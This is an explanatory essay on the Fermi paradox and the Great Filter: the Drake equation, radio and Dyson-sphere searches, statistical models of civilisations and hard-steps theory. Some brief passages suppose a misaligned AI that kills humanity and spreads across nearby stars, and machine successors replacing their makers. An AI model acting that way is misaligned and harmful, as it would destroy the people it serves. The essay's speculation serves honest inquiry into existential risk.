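# Do Technological Species Destroy Themselves or Give Way to Successors, and What Does This Say About AI Risk?

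## What is the question, and what facts does it start from?

Astronomers, biologists and philosophers have long asked what usually becomes of a species that acquires powerful technology. It may destroy itself, give way to machines or other successors, or survive and keep control of its own future. Humanity is the only known example and its outcome is still unknown, so nobody can answer by counting cases. The arguments start instead from the fact that no search has found a confirmed sign of another civilisation, although the galaxy holds on the order of 100 billion stars, many of them with planets and many far older than the Sun. Some writers take this as evidence that technological species tend not to survive. Artificial intelligence is part of the debate because a machine that its makers cannot control might end their civilisation and might also continue it.

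The question could be about species that fail to manage a technology or species that lose to a more advanced civilisation. The literature is mainly concerned with technology, and the idea of a fatal encounter has much less support. In *The Great Filter*, a review that grew out of an astronomy symposium, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) call this idea "deadly probes" and treat it as an offshoot of the worry about AI, with superintelligent machines from elsewhere as the killers. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, had already found it hard to understand why machines that hunt down other life would not also settle the systems they visit, since settling would give them more machines and deny resources to rivals. A fatal encounter also requires at least one civilisation to have survived its own technology, so not every species can end this way.

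### Four outcomes

Self-destruction here means the permanent end of a technological species by its own doing, with no successor that continues its technology. A collapse followed by recovery does not count. Bostrom points out in *Where Are They?* (2008) that a thousand-year setback is trivial when some planets are billions of years older than Earth, because a species there could have failed many times and still had ample time to spread.

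Succession means that control over a civilisation's future passes from its biological founders to other agents, such as machines, with or without the founders' consent. An expansive successor spreads through space and visibly uses the matter and energy it reaches. A quiet successor also lasts, but stays at home or spreads without visible effects. In the remaining outcome, the civilisation survives under its founders' control.

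| Outcome | Do the founders keep control? | Does a technological civilisation continue? | Could distant astronomers see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | No | No | No |
| Expansive successor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quiet successor | No | Yes | No |
| Survival under the founders' control | Yes | Yes | Only if the founders expand or broadcast |

Human extinction and a civilisation going silent are therefore different events. Suppose a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people it should serve, killed everyone and then surrounded the nearby stars with solar collectors. Humanity would be extinct, but its civilisation would be far easier to detect than it is today. Conversely, a species that is safe and content at home may use so little energy that nobody elsewhere notices it. A silent planetary system might contain ruins, a machine whose activity is too faint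 to detect, or a flourishing people, and we cannot tell which with present telescopes.

### Fermi's question and the Drake equation

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked some colleagues over lunch where all the extraterrestrials were. Bostrom considers how quickly they could spread using self-replicating probes, which would land on a planet or asteroid, mine it for materials, build copies of themselves and send the copies onward. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. At a tenth of the speed of light, such probes could reach every planet in it within a couple of million years, and at a hundredth, within perhaps twenty million. Evolution took billions of years to produce a technological species on Earth, so a civilisation with even a modest head start would have had time to get here.

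The radio astronomer Frank Drake came at the matter from another side. For a small meeting in 1961 on the search for signals, he wrote down what one would need to know to estimate the number of civilisations within earshot:

$$N = R_* \cdot f_p \cdot n_e \cdot f_l \cdot f_i \cdot f_c \cdot L$$

Here $N$ is the number of civilisations in the galaxy whose signals humans could in principle detect now, and the terms on the right are:

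- $R_*$, the number of suitable stars that form in the galaxy each year
- $f_p$, the fraction of those stars with planets
- $n_e$, the average number of planets per such system that could support life
- $f_l$, the fraction of those planets on which life appears
- $f_i$, the fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves
- $f_c$, the fraction of intelligent species that develop detectable communications
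- $L$, the average length of time, in years, for which they remain detectable

The first six terms multiply to give a birth rate, the number of new communicating civilisations per year. Multiplying that rate by a lifetime gives the number alive at any moment, just as a school that admits 100 pupils a year and keeps each for six years has 600 pupils. If the birth rate is one per year, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic, $N$ equals $L$. If civilisations last 100 years, the galaxy then contains 100 of them, or one for every billion stars. If they last ten million years, there is one for every 10,000 stars.

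Astronomers and biologists could hope to study the other terms, but $L$ depended on politics and weapons. Drake introduced it at the height of the Cold War, when humanity, the only known civilisation, had possessed nuclear weapons for sixteen years. Self-destruction first entered the search for extraterrestrial intelligence in this way. The German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner argued in *Science* in 1961 that civilisations probably have limited lifetimes, and he listed the destruction of all life, the destruction of higher life, degeneration, and a loss of interest in science and technology among the possible causes. The Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii and the American astronomer Carl Sagan took up the same worry in their 1966 book, *Intelligent Life in the Universe*.

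Because $L$ is an average, a few long-lived civilisations can make it large. If 99 civilisations in 100 destroy themselves within a century and the other lasts 100 million years, the average is still about a million years. Self-destruction alone would therefore make the galaxy quiet only if it were close to universal.

$L$ also combines outcomes that the table above separates. It measures how long a civilisation can be detected, and a civilisation may stop being detectable because it died, lost interest (as von Hoerner saw), switched to transmissions that leak less into space, or was taken over by quiet machines. A successor that kept broadcasting would lengthen $L$ even if the civilisation's founders were long dead. More recently, the astronomer Michael Garrett has proposed AI as the reason $L$ might be short.

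### The Great Filter

Hanson dropped the question of signals and asked about expansion. He set out a path from dead matter to a civilisation that visibly colonises space, in nine stages:

1. the right kind of star system, with organic compounds
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
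8. humanity's present stage
9. a colonisation explosion

He argues that at least one of the steps must be much harder than it looks, because nothing in view appears to have reached the ninth stage. He does not claim that the list is complete. The Great Filter is the combined improbability of all the steps from dead matter to a lasting civilisation that expands visibly through space. The early filter is the part before humanity's present stage, and the late filter is the part after it.

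A little algebra shows how the two parts trade off. Let $M$ be the number of star systems in view, $p_{\text{early}}$ the chance that a system produces a species at humanity's stage, and $p_{\text{late}}$ the chance that such a species goes on to expand visibly. The expected number of visible expansions is

$$M \cdot p_{\text{early}} \cdot p_{\text{late}}$$

Bostrom puts the number of stars in the observable universe at about $10^{22}$. Taken at face value, an empty sky then suggests that the two probabilities multiply to something like $10^{-22}$ or less. (The effective $M$ is smaller, because astronomers see distant galaxies as they were long ago.) If one system in a million produced a species like ours, the chance of going on from there would have to be around $10^{-16}$. If the early steps alone account for the $10^{-22}$, going on from there could be easy. Hanson therefore concludes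 that evidence that life evolves readily should make us more pessimistic about our future. Judging whether the early steps are that hard depends on the history of life on Earth. Critics at the symposium that Wilman and colleagues summarise also object that the search of the sky has barely begun.

A species can fail to pass a late filter without destroying itself. A species that never leaves home doesn't reach the ninth stage, and neither does a successor that stays quiet. Hanson allows the colonists to be machine intelligences, whether artificial or copied from human minds, so an AI that replaced its makers and spread across the galaxy would have passed the filter.

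The difference between Drake's $N$ and Hanson's ninth stage affects how we interpret the observations, because radio surveys search for civilisations that transmit, whether or not they have ever left their planet, while waste-heat surveys search for those that use a large share of a star's or a galaxy's energy.

### Radio searches

Most radio searches look for signals confined to a very narrow range of frequencies, because no known natural source produces signals that narrow. Astronomers measure a transmitter's strength by its equivalent isotropic radiated power, which is the power it would need to appear just as bright if it radiated equally in all directions. For a focused beam, this figure is much higher than the power the transmitter actually uses.

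Breakthrough Listen, the best-known current programme, observed 692 nearby stars and later extended the survey to 1,327. It found no transmitters, with detection limits of about $10^{13}$ watts, roughly the equivalent power of the radar at the former Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico. A telescope beam also covers stars behind its target, and Mason, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch*, used a model of the Milky Way to estimate how many. For 1,229 of the pointings, the model gave 6.18 million stars, compared with about 288,000 that an earlier analysis had found in the Gaia satellite's catalogue. They conclude that at most about one in 100,000 star systems within 2.5 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,000 light years) hosts a transmitter above $5 \times 10^{16}$ watts that is on nearly all the time.

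These stars are simulated. Counting only catalogued stars would loosen the limit by a factor of two or three, since out to about 3 kiloparsecs the model puts some 368,000 stars in the beams of the Green Bank telescope and the catalogue lists 148,000. The conditions on the signal matter more. It has to fall within the observed frequencies, hardly drift in frequency, and have about 5,000 times the equivalent power of the Arecibo radar. With the illustrative birth rate of one civilisation per year, a limit of one system in 100,000 corresponds to an average $L$ of about a million years. The survey is therefore evidence against a galaxy full of long-lived civilisations only if nearly all of them run extremely powerful beacons.

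Other searches cover fewer stars but can detect fainter signals. *Dual-Backend Multibeam Position Switching Targeted SETI Observations toward Nearby Active Planet-Hosting Systems* (2025) reports that FAST, the 500-metre dish in China, found no narrowband transmitter above $3.98 \times 10^8$ watts between 1.05 and 1.45 gigahertz, a limit about 25,000 times lower than the Arecibo benchmark. The volunteer-computing project described in *SETI@home* (2025) has also used FAST to check candidate signals from its older Arecibo data, and had re-observed 80 of them when the paper appeared.

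Narrowband searches miss almost all signals spread over wide bands, as human transmissions increasingly are. In *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, which has yet to pass peer review, Croft (2026) looked for excess broadband emission at 2 to 4 gigahertz from stars within 100 parsecs (about 326 light years). Fifty-one stars closely matched the position of a radio source, compared with one or two expected by chance. Fifty are known natural emitters, and the remaining source turned out not to be at its star's position. Croft then measured the radio brightness at the position of nearly every star in the sample and found no more detections among the eligible stars than expected by chance.

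The resulting limits allow very few stars to host a transmitter, but they apply only to very powerful transmitters. Fewer than about one in 43,000 stars outside the known classes of radio emitter host a steady transmitter above roughly $10^{10}$ watts per hertz. For a typical single star, the survey could have detected about $4 \times 10^8$ watts per hertz. Croft quotes an estimate of about 400 watts per hertz for Earth's combined leakage, a million times less, so the survey would not have detected a copy of present-day Earth around any of those 210,191 stars. Scaling the same estimate up to a civilisation that uses all the sunlight falling on its planet gives a signal that is still a thousand times too faint.

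### Waste heat around stars

A civilisation must eventually release the energy it uses as heat, whatever it uses the energy for and whether or not it wants to be found. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for stars surrounded by structures that capture their light. These structures, now called Dyson spheres, would absorb visible light and glow in the infrared, typically at a few hundred kelvin.

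The most discussed search of this kind is Project Hephaistos, based in Uppsala. Suazo and colleagues (2024) used data from Gaia and two infrared surveys, 2MASS and WISE, to narrow five million objects to seven candidates, labelled A to G. All were M dwarfs, the small red stars that make up most of the galaxy's stars, and all gave off more infrared light than natural processes at the star could easily explain. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) added three similar stars, H to J, and found that the stars themselves look ordinary, with no sign that they are young, which might have explained warm dust around them.

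Astronomers soon suspected that background objects caused the infrared excesses. WISE cannot separate sources within about 6 arcseconds of each other at 12 micrometres, or within 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres. A dusty galaxy far behind the star, faint in visible light and bright in the infrared, would therefore look like an infrared excess from the star. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources near candidates A, B and G, which suggested distant galaxies with active black holes. Their sharper radio images in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) showed that the source near G is a background galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star.

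In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report that the James Webb Space Telescope found a galaxy about one arcsecond away on the sky from each of two more candidates, D and E. The star supplies about 80 per cent of D's light at 5.6 micrometres but only about 2 per cent at 15 micrometres, where most of the light comes from the galaxy. A Dyson sphere of the proposed temperature would fit within the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That is far too small for the telescope to separate from the star, so the separate source of the longer-wavelength light cannot be a Dyson sphere.

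*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) examined older images of the candidates and found strong signs of a background galaxy for B and C, suggestive signs for A, and ambiguous ones for E, F, H and J. Candidates D and I looked cleanest, but D still turned out to be contaminated, so a clean result in the older images is only weak evidence against contamination. The same paper cites an estimate by Andrew Blain that such galaxies are common enough to account for all seven original candidates by chance alignment. Seven coincidences among five million objects need no further explanation, and it would be surprising if the unresolved cases turned out differently.

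Even if every candidate is explained some other way, the search would rule out less than its sample size suggests, because its filters discard stars that look young or dusty, and a real Dyson sphere could look like one of those. Zackrisson and colleagues describe the project's earlier upper limits as relatively weak, except for spheres that cover most of their star.

### Waste heat from galaxies

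Observing whole galaxies tests Hanson's ninth stage more directly. If colonisation takes millions of years and galaxies last for billions, nearly every galaxy should be either untouched or thoroughly occupied. An occupied galaxy would contain what astronomers call a Kardashev Type III civilisation, one that controls most of its galaxy's starlight.

The G-HAT project (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technology) used WISE to look for them. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright and colleagues (2014) knew of only one earlier search of galaxies, which had found none that captured more than about three quarters of its starlight. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in a later paper with the same title, surveyed about 100,000 galaxies. None turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into mid-infrared heat, and only 50 were bright enough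 in the infrared to be consistent with more than 50 per cent. Those 50 are not strong candidates, since they include well-known dusty galaxies such as Arp 220.

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, used a lower threshold on a smaller sample of 19,617 galaxies. For each galaxy, they took the measured infrared light, added a margin for error, and calculated the most waste heat it could contain. This limit was typically 2 or 3 per cent of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. They then used a standard rule to generalise to all nearby galaxies. If a fraction $f$ of galaxies hosted such a civilisation, the chance of finding none among $N$ galaxies would be $(1-f)^N$, which drops to 5 per cent when $f$ is about $3/N$. On this basis, at most 0.016 per cent of nearby galaxies convert 21 per cent or more of a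 Milky Way's starlight into heat at around 300 kelvin.

The 0.016 per cent limit is less firm than it sounds, because $N$ includes only galaxies whose infrared light is too faint to hide that much waste heat. The limit implies an $N$ of about 18,600, so the calculation leaves out roughly 1,000 galaxies that were too bright, rather than counting them as possible detections. Colour filters had already removed other galaxies that look like dusty starbursts or active black holes, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a Type III civilisation would look much the same. They report that the limit barely changes without the filters, but that calculation still leaves out the galaxies that are too bright. Those galaxies are very probably natural, since dust and young stars explain others like them. Still, the survey directly shows only that about 95 per cent of its galaxies have no such civilisation,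 and the 0.016 per cent limit assumes a natural explanation for the rest.

Among galaxies of this kind, expansive civilisations that use a fifth or more of the starlight are rare or absent, whether founders or successors run them. A civilisation that spreads widely but uses one per cent of the starlight would go undetected. A recent one would too, because at the sample's typical distance, the light that WISE recorded left its galaxy some 270 million years ago.

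## Does the silent sky show that most civilisations fail?

The surveys have turned up no expansive civilisation. That absence is the last premise of Hanson's argument, which runs as follows:

1. Life spreads into any place it can use, and technological life should do the same.
2. A civilisation somewhat more advanced than ours could settle other star systems.
3. Settlement on that scale would visibly alter the places it reached.
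4. Everything astronomers see looks unaltered.

From these he infers that no civilisation close enough for us to see has started expanding and kept going. Such a civilisation could have started in an enormous number of places, so at least one step towards it must be extremely improbable. That step could be the origin of life or of sex, in which case the sky would be silent even if every civilisation flourished.

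### How large the filter has to be

Hanson makes the observation precise with a sum over space and time. Suppose expansions travel at nearly the speed of light, so that one that starts $t$ light years away needs about $t$ years to get here. Let $F$ be the chance, per unit of volume, that an expansion has begun by a given date. The expected number that should have reached us is then

$$\int_0^T 4\pi t^2 \, F(T-t) \, dt$$

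where $4\pi t^2 \, dt$ is the volume of a thin shell at distance $t$, and $T$ is the age of the universe less a million years. If this number were much larger than one, something would almost certainly have arrived. To keep it near one, the chance per star must again be no more than about $10^{-22}$.

He then shows how a filter of that size could arise without any single step being extremely unlikely. He counts roughly nine difficult biological transitions and adds two more steps, a suitable planet around a suitable star at the beginning and humanity's own success or failure at the end. If on average one case in a hundred gets through each of the eleven steps, then one in $100^{11}$, or $10^{22}$, gets through them all. Wilman and colleagues explain that, for a biological step, one in a hundred means that the step typically takes about 30 billion years but happened to take about 0.3 billion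 on Earth.

Ten of these eleven factors belong to steps we have already passed. The eleventh, the late filter, is a factor of 100 that covers civilisations that permanently ban colonisation as well as those that destroy themselves. A 99 per cent failure rate would be dreadful for humanity, but it accounts for only two of the 22 orders of magnitude. Hanson thinks it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage escapes nuclear war or ecological ruin. Even that would leave a factor of $10^{16}$ to explain, and he expects most of it to lie in biology. The equal split among the steps is only an illustration, though, and the argument doesn't establish how much of the filter belongs to the last step.

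### Why a late filter must stop almost everyone

Suppose that $K$ civilisations reached our stage early enough for us to see what became of them, and that each had an independent chance $q$ of expanding visibly. The probability that none did is

$$(1-q)^K \approx e^{-Kq}$$

If there were a million such civilisations, a hazard that stopped 99 in 100 would still leave 10,000 expanding. For the sky to have even a 50 per cent chance of being silent, the probability $q$ that a civilisation gets through would have to be below about $7 \times 10^{-7}$, or less than one in a million.

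This requirement rules out most familiar disasters as explanations. Bostrom points out that asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes strike at random, so some civilisations would escape them by luck and could go on to colonise the universe. He thinks a better candidate would be a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always leads to disaster. A danger can therefore deserve great effort on Earth even if it would destroy far too few civilisations to explain the silent sky.

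Hanson makes the same complaint about proposals that civilisations outgrow the urge to expand. He quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who held that a species must either destroy itself or lose its taste for territory and aggression in every individual. Hanson replies that they give no reason to expect such uniformity. If a sizeable share of civilisations turned peaceful and stayed at home, the others would still expand, so this would explain only a small part of the filter.

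Several weaker hazards could in principle combine to explain the silent sky. Six independent dangers that each stopped nine civilisations in ten would leave one in a million. But this requires that every species face all six, whatever its biology or politics, and that surviving the earlier ones not make it much safer from the rest.

### Is expansion feasible, wanted and visible?

If any of the first three premises is false, explaining the silence requires a smaller filter or none. Feasibility looks the most secure of the three, because even slow travel would be enough. Hanson concedes that interstellar space may be so harsh that fast travel is effectively impossible, in which case a civilisation could survive indefinitely without reaching another star. But *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (Kipping and Lewis, 2024) cites modelling in which probes moving at 30 kilometres per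 second, about the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, settle the galaxy in less than roughly a billion years, because the stars' own motions help to carry them around.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg extend the argument to other galaxies. They argue that a civilisation already spanning many stars could send probes across the whole reachable universe with modest energy and resources, and that humanity could probably do so one day. This makes the silence harder to explain, because visitors could have come from far more places. SciTechDaily quotes a comment on the paper that puts the difference at "a factor of billions". Nobody has built such probes, and the case for them is that no known physical law rules them out.

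Whether civilisations would want to expand is less certain. Hanson argues that selection favours expansion. Even if most of a civilisation's members are content at home, the few who leave will multiply, and their descendants will eventually outnumber everyone else. He observes that when imperial China closed itself to exploration, competing peoples filled the gap. He also argues that even people absorbed in virtual reality would want more matter and energy to run their computers. Bostrom adds that a civilisation might change its mind after 50,000 years, a delay too short to matter here, and that a single expansionist civilisation is enough to fill the galaxy. This last point is much weaker if there have been only three civilisations than if there have been a million.

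Wilman and colleagues describe the opposing view, that lasting civilisations have to stop growing. If human energy use kept rising by 2.6 per cent a year, the waste heat alone would start to warm the planet by about 2250. On one proposal, the "sustainability solution", civilisations that tried to grow exponentially across the galaxy collapsed before anyone could detect them, and any that remain grow slowly or not at all. But they also accept that a civilisation could spread across the galaxy before it stopped growing. Limits on growth would therefore explain the silence only if they kept nearly all civilisations at home or made their settlements very hard to detect. Hanson names another exception, a government that could suppress the variation selection needs by controlling reproduction, local economic growth and the spread of ideas. This would explain much of the silence only if such governments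 existed almost everywhere.

If the premise that expansion would be visible rested only on waste-heat surveys, it would be the weakest of the three, because those surveys miss civilisations that use little starlight. Hanson lists other reasons a living universe might look dead: giant structures may be impossible to build, the most efficient ones may preserve a star's natural appearance, or colonists may prefer dark matter and leave the stars alone. Even without waste-heat surveys, though, we would know if colonists had taken over the Earth or rebuilt most of the asteroid belt, although we could miss small outposts.

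He is more sceptical of the "zoo hypothesis", in which advanced civilisations deliberately hide from us. They might well set aside a few places as nature reserves, but making everything we can see a reserve would require almost identical preferences across the universe and a way to police dissenters. By one estimate he cites, a dissenter with the energy of a single star could send an intermittent signal that we could detect from anywhere in the visible universe. Quiet technology doesn't require this coordination, so it is the more credible way the visibility premise could be false.

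### Best guesses and whole distributions

How surprising the silence is also depends on how many civilisations we had reason to expect. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the usual estimates are misleading because people multiply together their best guesses for the factors in the Drake equation as if they knew the true values.

The average number of planets with life can be large even when the galaxy has a good chance of being empty. Suppose the galaxy has 100 million suitable planets, and we think it equally likely that life starts on nearly all of them or on one in a trillion. The average of the two cases is about 50 million planets with life, but only because the first case has so many. Someone who saw only that average would be very surprised to find the galaxy empty, even though we gave that about a 50% chance.

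Sandberg, Drexler and Ord replaced each best guess with a probability distribution. For most factors, they spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude. The fraction of planets with life that evolve intelligence, for example, was as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.1 and 1. For the origin of life, they modelled the rate at which chemistry produces living things and let it vary over dozens of orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how life began. They then drew a random value for each factor, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times.

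The mean was about 27 million detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, but the median was 0.32. The probability of fewer than one such civilisation was 52 per cent for the galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. The universe has something like $10^{11}$ galaxies, but the probability falls only this much because the uncertainty about the origin of life spans far more than eleven orders of magnitude. On these figures, an empty sky is unsurprising, and we can explain it without supposing that civilisations inevitably fail, though the result is not evidence that they survive either.

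Critics object that the model's result comes almost entirely from uncertainty about the origin of life. In one re-run, the range for that factor came from published estimates, as it did for the other factors. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe fell to 0.004 per cent, while the chance that we are alone in the galaxy stayed at about 50 per cent. The chance for the galaxy also fell, to 6 per cent, when life was assumed to arise on at least one suitable planet in a hundred and other factors were given somewhat more generous values. Critics also note that wider uncertainty nearly always makes an empty universe more likely, because a fraction can't exceed one but can be arbitrarily small. Even the discovery of a possible new route to life could have that effect if it made researchers less sure how often life arises.

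The last objection is a good reason to choose the distributions carefully. But the paradox returns only if someone can show that none of the factors is tiny, and nobody has done this for the origin of life. Published estimates are a poor substitute, since they are guesses too. The claim that we could easily be alone in the galaxy holds under more changes to the model than the same claim about the universe, but the claim about the universe is the one that matters for a filter of $10^{22}$.

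### Why intermediate numbers need fine-tuning

Kipping and Lewis start from the balance of births and deaths. They divide space into $N_T$ "seats", which might be planets or star systems, of which $N_O$ are occupied by a technological species. Empty seats fill at a rate $\lambda_B$ and occupied seats empty at a rate $\lambda_D$. In a steady state the two flows are equal:

$$(N_T - N_O)\,\lambda_B = N_O\,\lambda_D$$

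Writing $F$ for the occupied fraction $N_O/N_T$ and $\lambda$ for the ratio $\lambda_B/\lambda_D$, this becomes

$$F = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

In their simulation with 1,000 seats, a birth rate of 3 and a death rate of 0.2 give a ratio of 15, and the population settles around 937.5. Nearly every seat is full when the ratio is far above one and empty when it is far below one, where $F$ is roughly equal to $\lambda$.

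They rule out a galaxy full of civilisations because we see no sign of one and because Earth had no technological species for almost all of its history. A search of 10,000 stars can then expect to succeed only if $\lambda$ is well above $10^{-4}$ but no higher than about one. As far as anyone knows, though, $\lambda$ could be $10^{-30}$. They call this fine-tuning because a hopeful searcher needs an unknown quantity to fall within a narrow part of its possible range for no known reason.

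They borrow an analogy from the physicist Edwin Jaynes. If you drop an unknown chemical into many beakers of water, you should expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none. It would dissolve in half only if the small differences between beakers straddled the point at which it starts to dissolve. If you spread the probability of $\lambda$ evenly over orders of magnitude, the probability density of $F$ is proportional to $1/[F(1-F)]$, which is likewise high near zero and one and low in between.

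The severity of the problem depends on the smallest value allowed for $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is spread evenly over orders of magnitude from $10^{-30}$ to 1, the probability that it falls in the useful range, from $10^{-4}$ to 1, is 4 in 30, or 13 per cent. This rises to 40 per cent if the smallest value is $10^{-10}$, and falls to 4 per cent if it is $10^{-100}$. Kipping and Lewis see no sensible lower limit and so regard the prospects as poor, but much of that pessimism comes from the choice of range.

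They also consider three other explanations. The population may still be growing, though if a galaxy fills in under a billion years, we would have to be living in the brief middle of the process. Expanding civilisations may fill most of the universe but not have reached us yet. Or every species may reach a limit on technology near our own level, though they consider this explanation contrived.

A nearly empty galaxy would not show that civilisations die young, because they might instead arise rarely. If a technological species arises at each suitable site once in a trillion years and lasts a million years, about $10^{-6}$ of the sites will be occupied at any moment. The fraction is the same if one arises every billion years and lasts a thousand.

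### How far silence should change our minds

Bayes's rule combines these considerations into an updated probability for each hypothesis. It multiplies the hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, apply the rule to the Great Filter by treating every planet as a failed trial. When they initially assume that all values of the unknown probabilities are equally likely, the expected chance of passing the late filter falls as the number of silent planets grows.

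A case with four possibilities illustrates the mechanism. Suppose that either zero or a million other civilisations reached our stage within view, at even odds. Independently of that number, the chance $q$ that such a civilisation expands visibly is either 0.1 or $10^{-8}$, also at even odds.

| Others at our stage | Chance $q$ of visible expansion | Probability before | Chance of silence | Probability after |
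|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 25% | 1 | 33.4% |
| 0 | $10^{-8}$ | 25% | 1 | 33.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 25% | practically 0 | practically 0% |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-8}$ | 25% | 0.99 | 33.1% |

Silence rules out the third row, where we should see about 100,000 expansions, and leaves the other three almost equally probable. The probability of the low $q$ and the probability that we had no predecessors both rise from 50 to about 67 per cent.

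The update is modest because an empty past explains the silence just as well as a severe late filter does. If nobody came before us, as in half of the cases here, the sky is silent whatever $q$ is. Silence therefore has a probability of about one half if $q$ is high and nearly one if $q$ is low, so it is only about twice as likely under the low $q$. Someone who initially gave the low $q$ a probability of 1 per cent, perhaps because so few dangers could stop almost every civilisation, would raise it to about 2 per cent.

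The result depends heavily on the prior chance that we had no predecessors. If that chance is 10 per cent instead of 50, silence raises the probability of the low $q$ from 50 to about 91 per cent, and if it is 1 per cent, to about 99. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's 38 per cent would give about 72, though their figure counts civilisations detectable at one time, so it is only a proxy for the number that ever reached our stage. The dispute over the origin of life therefore bears on our own future, because the silence should worry you more if you are more confident that others came before us.

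It matters as much whether the chances of passing the early and late steps are independent. Verendel and Häggström suggest that they may rise and fall together, because universes may be generally friendly or generally hostile to complexity. In the extreme version of the toy case, a million predecessors always come with the high $q$ and an empty past with the low one, so silence makes the low $q$ practically certain. If the pairing is reversed, silence is almost equally likely in both cases, and we learn almost nothing about $q$ from it.

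A low $q$ need not mean self-destruction, since civilisations that survive without expanding also lower it. The toy case compares a $q$ of 0.1 with one ten million times smaller. If the high value were 0.5, every probability in the table would stay the same to the precision shown, so we cannot use silence there to tell whether half of all civilisations fail to expand or nine in ten do. We could if we had only a few predecessors. With five, for example, silence would have a 59 per cent chance at a $q$ of 0.1 and a 3 per cent chance at 0.5. But when the number of predecessors could lie anywhere across dozens of orders of magnitude, it is unlikely to fall in such a narrow range.

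## Could the improbable steps all lie behind us?

The more of the filter lies in our past, the weaker the silence is as a warning about our future. But an early filter would not make us safe. Bostrom notes that the filter could lie both behind us and ahead, since intelligent life might rarely arise and also rarely last.

The early steps all happened on Earth, but this is poor evidence that they are easy. Every species that asks the question lives on a planet where they all happened, whether that is true of a large share of suitable planets or of one in $10^{15}$. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because only certain places contain observers. Researchers have therefore looked for clues in when each step happened and whether it happened more than once.

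### Carter's coincidence

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) set out his reasoning in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Evolution has little to do with how long a star burns, so intelligent observers could typically take much less time to evolve than the star's lifetime, about the same time, or much more. If they took much less, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If they took about the same time, the match would be a coincidence. If they take much more, most planets become uninhabitable before observers evolve, and on the few where observers do evolve, they usually appear late, as we did on Earth. Carter chose the last option and concluded that beings like us are rare.

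He put the long wait down to a small number of hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time $T$ and must complete $n$ hard steps in order, with expected waiting times $a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_n$. The chance that it finishes them all is approximately

$$P \approx \frac{T^n}{n!\; a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n}$$

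With four hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 16 times as likely to complete them. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) builds a model of expanding civilisations on this formula and notes that the timing of human cancers, which typically require six or seven unlikely mutations, follows the same kind of power law.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the number of steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter shows that the last of $n$ hard steps comes, on average, a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of the way through the habitable period. A species that appears halfway through should have passed about one hard step, and he originally proposed one or two. Climate models have since suggested that the brightening Sun will make the Earth unfit for complex life in about a billion years. We would then be about four fifths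 of the way through, which fits about four steps. Carter's later estimate was five or six, and another analysis could not exclude twelve. We cannot narrow the number much further using the history of one planet.

### Five locks and one hour

Hanson illustrates the model with a lock-picker who has one hour to open five locks in order, by trial and error. The first lock has one dial and each later lock has one more, so each takes ten times as long as the one before. Hanson then looks only at the rare cases in which all five locks open within the hour.

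| Lock | Expected time to open it (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 |

The picker succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. In the successful attempts, the easy locks take about their usual time, but the 10-hour lock and the 100-hour lock take equally long, because a very hard lock has almost the same tiny chance of opening in any minute of the hour. Its difficulty affects how often the picker succeeds but has almost no effect on how long each lock takes in a successful attempt. If the last lock had six dials, success would be ten times rarer, but that lock would still take about a quarter of an hour in a successful attempt.

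Elapsed time can therefore help separate easy steps from hard ones, but it cannot rank the hard ones, because a step that took a billion years may have an expected time of ten billion years or ten trillion. A step that took a tiny fraction of the available time was probably easy, which is why Bostrom considers the quick evolution of *Homo sapiens* from earlier hominids a weak candidate for the filter.

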